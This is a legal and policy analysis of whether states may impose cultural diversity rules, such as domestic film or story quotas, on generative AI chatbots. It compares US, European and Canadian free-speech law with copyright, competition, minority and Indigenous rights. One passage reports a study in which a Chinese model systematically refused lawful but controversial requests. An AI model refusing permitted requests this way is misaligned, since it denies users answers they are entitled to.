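The European Convention on Human Rights gives the state a more positive role. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is set out in a sufficiently clear law, serves one of the aims listed in the article, and is "necessary in a democratic society", which largely means proportionate.

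The European Court of Human Rights also treats the state as the ultimate guarantor of pluralism. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), a company had won a national television licence in 1999 but waited almost ten years for frequencies, while established broadcasters dominated the market. The Court ruled against Italy. It held that, besides not interfering with broadcasters, a state must give newcomers effective access to the market so that programmes as a whole reflect the variety of opinions in society.

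In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that Moldova did not breach Article 10 when it revoked the licence of NIT, an opposition-leaning station. Moldova required national broadcasters to present political news in a balanced way, and NIT had repeatedly violated that rule. The Court reached its decision partly because Moldova had tried milder penalties first. It distinguished internal pluralism (a range of views within one broadcaster's programmes) from external pluralism (a range of views across the market) and said courts should consider the two together.

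For chatbots, a rule on internal pluralism would require a single chatbot to offer varied answers, while external pluralism would come from a choice of chatbots. A company could argue that users who want a different view can open a competitor's app. But different companies' models often give similar answers, so the number of chatbots may overstate how much external pluralism there is.

Neither case was about films or private ranking. *Demuth v. Switzerland* (2002) comes closer to cultural policy. Switzerland had refused a licence for a television channel about cars, partly because the channel would contribute little to the cultural and informational aims of Swiss broadcasting. The Court accepted the refusal. It gave Switzerland wide discretion because the channel was mainly commercial, and it mentioned the country's need to maintain cultural and linguistic pluralism.

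In *CELE submission to the Committee of Ministers' public consultation*, Garay and González Mama (2025) argue that any state mandate on generative AI should meet the usual tests of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. Vague definitions would fail the legality test. Garay and González Mama accept that AI could standardize expression, but point out that people still have libraries, newspapers and conversations. For that reason, the Court is unlikely to rule soon that a state has breached Article 10 merely by not regulating chatbots.

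### Canada: a test of proportion

Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects almost any attempt to convey meaning, so most cases depend on whether the government can justify a restriction under section 1. Under the test from *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the restriction must serve a pressing objective, be rationally connected to it, limit the right as little as reasonably possible, and do more good than harm.

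Quebec's language laws have produced a precedent on protecting a culture. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that protecting French was a serious aim but struck down a ban on other languages on commercial signs. It suggested that Quebec could require French to be more prominent than the other languages. The distinction between banning other languages and making French more prominent is similar to that between keeping foreign films off a home page and giving domestic ones a better position.

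The court has also deferred to legislatures when social science was inconclusive, as when it upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children in *Irwin Toy* (1989). It is warier of compelled speech. In 1995 it struck down a requirement for health warnings on tobacco packets, partly because the warnings were not attributed to the government. A chatbot company would therefore have a better case against a compulsory recommendation if users might mistake it for the company's own than if it were marked "included under Canadian law".

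A Canadian legislature can also override section 2(b) for renewable five-year periods by using the Charter's notwithstanding clause. Quebec did so after losing *Ford*. A government willing to accept the political consequences could do the same for a rule on AI.

### One film in three

Suppose a law requires a chatbot that recommends three films to include at least one domestic film, unless the user has named a country. The company may label that film, and users can turn the feature off.

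In the United States, such a rule would probably fail if Hawaii passed it for Hawaiian films. A federal version would change little because chatbots already favour American films. If a court held that a chatbot's answers were not the company's speech, the company would have little to object to, although its users might still sue. If the answers were its speech, Hawaii would argue that the rule depends on who made a film, not on what the film says. But the Supreme Court said in 1994 that a preference for certain speakers triggers strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference for certain content, and the law's purpose is to promote Hawaiian culture. Even under intermediate scrutiny, Hawaii would have to explain why it needs a third of each answer when the must-carry rules took up 1.2 per cent of cable channels. Cable companies also controlled the wire into the house, whereas chatbot users can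 easily open another app.

A Slovenian version would have a good chance under Article 10. A public register of Slovenian films would make the law clear. The government could argue that the rule protects other people's right to a plural supply of culture, and cite the near absence of Slovenian works from the country's streaming catalogues. The burden would be one labelled title that users could switch off. However, the Court's main pluralism cases concerned political opinion and scarce broadcasting frequencies, so the same reasoning might not apply to the nationality of films.

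Canada could probably justify the rule too. Its courts have accepted that protecting a language is a serious aim, there is good evidence that placement affects what people play, and the label and the off switch keep the restriction small. The company would argue that subsidies restrict it even less, but Canada could answer that subsidies pay for films without helping people find them.

### Three stories in ten

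Suppose a rule required 30 per cent of the stories a chatbot writes to have domestic themes when users have not chosen a setting. If the stories count as speech, the rule would face strict scrutiny in the United States because it prescribes subject matter, and it would almost certainly fail. Hawaii could not easily avoid this scrutiny by arguing that a machine has no rights, because a parent who asks for a bedtime story is receiving speech, and a novelist who asks for a draft is using a tool to produce it. Courts have long treated a special tax on a newspaper's ink and paper as a burden on the newspaper, and Barthold applies this analogy to language models.

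European and Canadian courts would have trouble with the word "domestic". The definition is arbitrary if a story counts as Slovenian only when it mentions a place like Lake Bled, and vague if officials decide case by case. The rule may also make plots less varied, as in the earlier example of 1,000 stories, so a Canadian judge could find no rational connection between it and diversity. The judge could also name several less restrictive options, such as offering three different stories. The European Court of Human Rights gives states more freedom to regulate broadcasting partly because television reaches a large audience at once, which hardly applies to a story told to one child.

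| | One domestic film in three | Domestic themes in 30% of stories |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably fails if the answer is speech | Almost certainly fails if the story is speech |
| Europe | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| Canada | Probably passes | Probably fails, unless the legislature overrides the Charter |

### Who decides what counts as culture?

Any domestic-content rule needs an official definition, and officials may write one that favors a folk song over a rap about the police. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that having the government decide when speech is unbalanced is worse than an imperfect market. Defenders of cultural policy can reply that companies already make similar decisions when they choose a recommender system, and don't have to disclose them. A legal definition is public, and people can challenge it. It can also depend on who made a film or what language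 it is in, rather than on what the film says. This reply works for rules about recommendations but is weak for rules about stories, because defining a domestic theme requires judging content.

Critics also say that such rules override what users ask for. Limiting the rules to open-ended requests would meet much of this objection, and letting users turn them off would meet most of the rest. Audiences also have an interest in hearing things they did not request. In *Turner*, the US Supreme Court called access to many information sources a purpose "of the highest order". In 1969 it had gone further and said that viewers' rights mattered more than broadcasters', but it relied on the scarcity of frequencies and has not extended that reasoning to the internet. Past choices are also an imperfect guide to what users want, because people can only choose from what they have come across. But listeners'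 rights can also defeat a rule, as Mackey argues about California's. Viewers who are shown a local film should still be able to choose a thriller instead.

A national quota may not help minorities and may even harm them. Suppose a Hungarian speaker in eastern Slovenia asks a chatbot for three films without naming a country or language. If it remembers her tastes, it might suggest three from Budapest, but a rule that counts only Slovenian productions would replace one of them with a film in the majority's language. A better rule would also count works in the country's minority languages, wherever they were made, much as France's radio quota counts songs in regional languages. Having no rule may be even worse for small minorities if the system favours popular works. But legislators answer mainly to majorities, so minorities cannot rely on them to write the better rule. *Centro Europa 7* could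 help minorities here, because the variety of opinions in a society includes theirs.

### Cultural protection as cover for censorship

China is the clearest documented case of a government controlling what AI systems write. In *“That Violates My Policies”*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) compared AI and speech law in six jurisdictions for a think tank that promotes free expression. They scored the United States at 93.8 per cent and China at 12 per cent, and reported that Chinese rules require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values". They also sent eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests each, and the model from the Chinese company Alibaba systematically refused to respond.

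China's rules are a form of ideological control, not a cultural diversity law, so they do not show that a film quota leads to censorship. But the same document can promote both diversity and ideological control. The 2023 Chinese measures that call for more diverse training data also require developers to uphold socialist core values. Democracies may also be tempted to impose ideological standards. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". Garay and González Mama warn that such official standards could promote conformity "under the guise of neutrality".

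The best reply to concerns about censorship is that a government set on it does not need a cultural diversity law, and that a rule can add works without removing any criticism. The 2005 Convention also forbids states from using it to infringe human rights, but it gives critics no court in which to enforce this. Safeguards in national law would matter more. An independent regulator could apply published criteria based on origin or language, and a court could review its decisions. Even so, if a ministry can make chatbots write more patriotic stories, its successors may use that power for other purposes. They would have much less scope to misuse a rule that only requires chatbots to name one domestic film.

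### Which tools burden speech least?

The table ranks the main tools from the lightest burden on speech to the heaviest.

| Tool | Effect on speech | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for works and open data | Adds speech and restricts nobody | Officials fund only what they like |
| Reports on how varied the answers are | Makes companies publish facts | The categories may contain a political judgement |
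| Levy on large services | Makes a service more expensive | The government targets companies it dislikes |
| User controls, such as several answers to choose from | Changes the form of answers but prescribes no content | Users may ignore them |
| Language standard | Prescribes quality | Examiners may impose official views of local history |
| Minimum share of recommendations | Prescribes some titles | Users may take them for honest advice |
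| Minimum share of training data | Interferes with the choice of sources | It affects every use of the model |
| Minimum share of themes in stories | Prescribes subject matter | The state shapes what people read and write |

Some of these positions depend on the details. In 2024 a US appeals court blocked even a reporting rule, a California requirement that platforms report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech. Requiring a count of domestic titles would be safer because a count is closer to plain fact. A levy on all large digital services would also be safer than one on chatbots alone, because American courts distrust taxes that single out a means of speech.

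A training-data quota ranks higher here than a duty to recommend certain films because it affects every conversation, including those about medicine or politics, and users cannot switch it off. Someone could reasonably reverse that order, since a quota doesn't dictate any particular answer. Limits on how artists may use AI are not part of the ranking, but they would also restrict expression, and artists could also cite the "right to use AI" in UNESCO's draft guidelines to oppose them.

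Penalties can change which rules are more restrictive. A fine for recommending too few Slovenian films costs the company money. If Slovenia blocked the chatbot instead, users would lose all its other answers too, and the film rule, one of the milder ones, would become more restrictive than a quota on stories.

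## Would other areas of law do the job better?

Cultural diversity law lets governments act, but it seldom gives an artist or a listener a claim against a company, whereas several other areas of law do. The table compares these other areas by the harm they cover, who can invoke them, whether they bind companies and what a successful claim achieves.

| Legal ground | Harm it covers | Who can invoke it | Does it bind companies? | Usual remedy |
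|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural diversity law | Fewer or less varied works in circulation | Governments and regulators | Only through national law | Quotas, prominence duties, public funds |
| Right to take part in cultural life | Obstacles to creating or enjoying culture | The people affected | Only through national law | Mostly recommendations from UN bodies |
| Anti-discrimination law | Worse treatment of a protected group | Members of the group, often equality bodies too | Yes, in jobs and many services | Compensation, or an order to change a practice |
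| Language and minority rights | Loss of a minority's language or culture | Members of the minority | Rarely | Schools, broadcasts and public services in the language |
| Indigenous rights | Use of a community's knowledge without consent | Indigenous communities | Only through national law | Power to refuse, or a share of the benefits |
| Copyright | Copying of a protected work | Authors and rights holders | Yes | Damages, an injunction or a licence |
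| Competition law | Abuse of market power | Competition authorities and injured firms | Yes | Fines and changes in conduct |

Copyright and competition law can cost a company billions, but they generally cover only narrow harms. Cultural rights impose duties mainly on states, although they cover almost everything that critics of AI complain about.

### The right to take part in cultural life

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognizes everyone's right to take part in cultural life. It also protects authors' interests in their work and the freedom that creative activity requires. More than 170 states are parties to the covenant, but the United States has never ratified it.

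In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, Xanthaki (2025), the UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, applies these rights to AI. She argues that when AI narrows the range of works people come across, they become worse at comparing them and so less free to choose. She also thinks people lose creative skills when they hand the repetitive parts of a craft to a machine. Cultural rights belong to people, so the parent who asks a chatbot for a story and the child both have them, whether or not the story counts as a cultural expression, which is a difficult question under the 2005 Convention.

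Xanthaki's evidence is uneven. She relies heavily on 86 replies to a questionnaire. For example, she supports her claim that AI tools cannot reproduce the microtones of Indian classical music by citing a submission from a centre for cyber law rather than a listening test. She also writes that AI promotes only what will sell, which seems to conflict with the finding that national music charts grew more distinct as streaming spread. But she does give a counterexample, the French-language service TV5MondePlus, which uses AI to promote works that viewers might otherwise overlook.

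Xanthaki's recommendations go well beyond the 2005 Convention. She wants governments to penalize developers who ignore cultural diversity, require impact assessments before companies deploy models, and ensure that ranking systems respect people's right to discover diverse works. She also calls for independent oversight and a complaints procedure that ordinary people can use. These recommendations are not yet binding, and she concedes that international law "does not have the teeth" for the job. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect these rights, but the legal obligation remains with states.

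The singer in Dakar whose songs never appear in recommendations would therefore have to complain about her government. A separate protocol lets victims take such complaints to a UN committee, but only about thirty states have joined it. She would first have to try the national courts, and the committee's findings do not have the force of a judgment. The special rapporteur can also write letters about alleged violations. Xanthaki's previous report to the United Nations mentions such letters to 29 countries and 37 other recipients, including private companies.

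### When the majority's culture is the default

Anti-discrimination law has better remedies, and in many countries it binds private employers and service providers. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that it still fails against generative AI, because courts identify discrimination by comparing a practice with a neutral baseline. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court could examine a specific rule, a power company's requirement that workers have a high-school diploma, which excluded more Black applicants than white ones and had no proven connection to the work. The Court could strike down the rule without proof that the company meant to discriminate.

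A language model offers no such target. Its answers are computed from billions of numbers, and nobody can trace a stereotype to any one of them. One company may have trained the model, a second adapted it and a third put it into a product. There is also no neutral baseline, because the model was trained mostly on English-language and Western text and reproduces that culture as the norm. Abiri and Towfigh call this condition epistemic subordination, in which one culture's way of knowing becomes the default and all others are treated as deviations.

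The argument is stronger for stories than for services. A court can often compare how a product treats two groups without examining the model itself. Abiri and Towfigh cite a benchmark on which the best models score 80.7 per cent in English and 57.0 per cent in Yoruba. If a bank's chatbot served Yoruba speakers that much worse, they could compare their treatment with that of English-speaking customers and challenge the bank's decision to use the chatbot. They would still have to persuade the court to treat language as a proxy for ethnic origin, which not every court will do.

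Anti-discrimination law is harder to apply to uniformity itself. If a chatbot tells every user that time is a river, no group gets a worse answer than another.

Abiri and Towfigh conclude that the law must regulate how developers build models, including their training data and alignment methods. They believe alignment changes a model's outputs but leaves its underlying knowledge intact. This probably overstates how fixed the default is. The experiment on climate answers suggests that some of the narrowing happens in post-training, the stage they consider superficial. The four technical projects they cite as grounds for hope also work mainly after a model's initial training. One adds small models from particular communities to a general one, and another builds post-training data for Indian languages with reviewers from each community. If such methods succeed, a law could set tests for the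 finished model and let developers decide how to pass them.

### Languages, minorities and Indigenous knowledge

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, another 1966 UN treaty, forbids states from denying members of minorities the right to enjoy their culture and use their language with others in their group. The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages adds detailed commitments on schools, courts and media, and each state chooses which ones to accept.

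Many of these rights work by giving a minority its own institutions. Abiri and Towfigh point out that a minority school can choose its own books, but if it adopts a chatbot, it also adopts the assumptions built into it. They believe such communities will never be able to build their own models. That seems too pessimistic now that a Welsh publisher, for example, can retrain a downloadable model, although most schools don't have the money or staff to do so.

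Minority rights offer stronger protection than cultural diversity law when the threat comes from the national majority, as with the quota that could leave a Hungarian speaker in Slovenia without Hungarian films. Slovenia's constitution specifically protects the Hungarian community's language and culture, so she would have a legal argument against the quota as well as a political one.

Language rights are less useful against a private chatbot, because most of the duties they create apply to public services. They also offer little protection for variety within a language. A chatbot that answered every Hungarian speaker in the standard Hungarian of Budapest would satisfy most language laws. Xanthaki warns that automated translation can shrink people's vocabulary, simplify their sentences and gradually erase regional forms.

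Indigenous rights include a power to refuse, which cultural diversity law lacks. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognizes the right of Indigenous peoples to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The declaration is not binding, although Canada and a few other countries have passed laws to carry it out.

The difference matters because adding a small language to an AI system can seem to increase diversity while wronging its speakers. Pham and Joubert (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI's negative impact on Indigenous knowledge*, report that OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech-to-text model, on 1,381 hours of Māori from websites without the community's consent. A culture ministry might count those hours as progress. Māori experts objected that outsiders could distort their culture using data that Māori had never agreed to share. The community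 has the better claim, since it bears the consequences of misuse, while other users lose only some variety in a commercial product. Requiring consent need not keep small languages out of AI systems. Xanthaki describes a project at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, that helps revive Indigenous languages using data the communities agreed to provide.

It can be hard to establish who may consent for a community, especially when the recordings come from many speakers and were already public. Cultural diversity law does not answer that question, because it deals with states.

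### Copyright and competition law

Copyright gives creators their most direct legal claims against AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Copyright is a far better tool than the 2005 Convention for a writer who wants payment or a say in how developers use a novel.

Copyright protects particular works but not styles. Xanthaki mentions the users who had ChatGPT redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki, who has long opposed AI. A generated picture that copied no specific drawing might not infringe copyright, however many people made one. Traditional designs have even less protection, because they often belong to a whole community or are too old for copyright. Xanthaki cites AI-generated art that imitates the style and methods of Indian artisans without crediting or paying them.

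One American copyright argument resembles the old fear that foreign films would crowd out local ones. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not presented enough evidence of harm. But he wrote that training a model on books could be unlawful if the model then flooded the market with competing books. He thought this would have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. The same week, Judge William Alsup rejected a similar argument, comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. If Chhabria's view prevails, copyright could protect new and little-known authors, who contribute a good deal to variety. But it would protect them only if a developer had copied their books, and they would have to prove the harm with sales figures.

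Competition law applies to another of Xanthaki's complaints, that a streaming service which also produces films tends to recommend its own. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping service above rivals in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. A film producer could make a similar argument against a streaming service, but would have to show that the service dominated its market. Netflix has large competitors, so its dominance would be hard to prove in most countries.

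More competition also doesn't guarantee more variety. If ten chatbot companies have equal market shares, the effective number of companies is 10, which would satisfy a competition authority, but if all ten recommend the same three films equally often, the effective number of films is 3. Different companies' models tend to give similar answers, so breaking up a large AI company might leave culture about as uniform as before. European merger law reflects the difference between competition and variety by letting a state oppose a merger to protect media plurality even when the merger raises no competition problem.

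### What the AI laws leave out

The EU's AI Act barely addresses cultural diversity. One recital mentions it while summarizing a set of voluntary ethical principles, but recitals impose no duties. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" training data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Abiri and Towfigh describe this requirement as a product-safety standard. It should help a hiring tool work properly for the people it assesses, but it doesn't normally cover a chatbot that writes stories, because such a chatbot is not normally high-risk.

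Crismani blames the Act's neutrality between sectors, which puts a system that shapes language or art under the same rules as one that manages a warehouse. Crismani also agrees with Abiri that an approach based on measurable risks misses too much, including a gradual loss of variety. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which can include harm to society as a whole. A regulator could try to count homogenization as one of these risks, but that would be a strained reading, because this part of the Act mainly covers dangers on the scale of a threat to public health or security.

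The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 countries separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty's preamble mentions people's participation in cultural affairs, but its principles do not include cultural diversity. IFCCD argues that the treaty covers cultural rights through Article 4, which requires AI activities to be consistent with existing human rights obligations. This is a sound reading for states bound by the 1966 Covenant, but it does not extend their obligations, since the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights.

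The treaty's main contribution could be procedural. States must have a system for assessing AI's effects on human rights and provide remedies where their other obligations require them. A government could include the right to take part in cultural life in its assessments without amending the treaty. But each state decides how to address private companies, and research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt. That exemption could cover much of the training that Abiri and Towfigh want to regulate. The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the treaty had 21 signatories the following month (Council of Europe, 2026), though a signature alone does not bind a state to carry it out.

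Crismani proposes filling the gap with compulsory cultural impact assessments for AI in media, the creative industries and education, and with diversity audits of training data. These duties would probably fit better in an AI law than in a broadcasting act. AI regulators can already demand technical documents from developers and fine them, while few culture ministries have anyone who could audit a model.

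### A loss without a victim

Suppose a chatbot writes bedtime stories for 100,000 Slovenian children, and 90,000 of the stories have the same plot. The children enjoy them. The company has copied no book, treated no group worse than another and shut out no competitor, and all the stories are in good Slovenian. Nobody has an obvious claim under copyright, anti-discrimination law, competition law or language rights, even though the children have a smaller variety of stories to tell one another.

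Cultural rights might cover this in principle, but a parent would struggle to show what her own child had lost. Cultural diversity law treats the range of works in a society as a public concern, as a clean-air law treats air quality. A government can therefore act on figures for the whole population, and before any individual suffers a loss that a court would recognize. Under the 2005 Convention, the government might still have to show that the stories affect the books Slovenians write, publish or find.

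Other areas of law can sometimes apply without an individual victim too. Competition authorities open investigations on their own initiative. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Belgian company had discriminated by announcing that it would not hire immigrants, although no rejected applicant had come forward. But the announcement still put a particular group at a disadvantage, and a competition authority still has to show harm to competition. Cultural diversity law, by contrast, can address a loss that falls on everyone equally.

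A government that can act without identifying a victim can also claim a loss that nobody has suffered. An author who sues for copyright infringement has to prove that someone copied the book, and the defendant can dispute the evidence. A culture ministry may not have to prove its claim unless national law requires it. The ministry should at least have to publish its measure of diversity, show that diversity has declined, and let the affected companies and artists challenge the figures in court.
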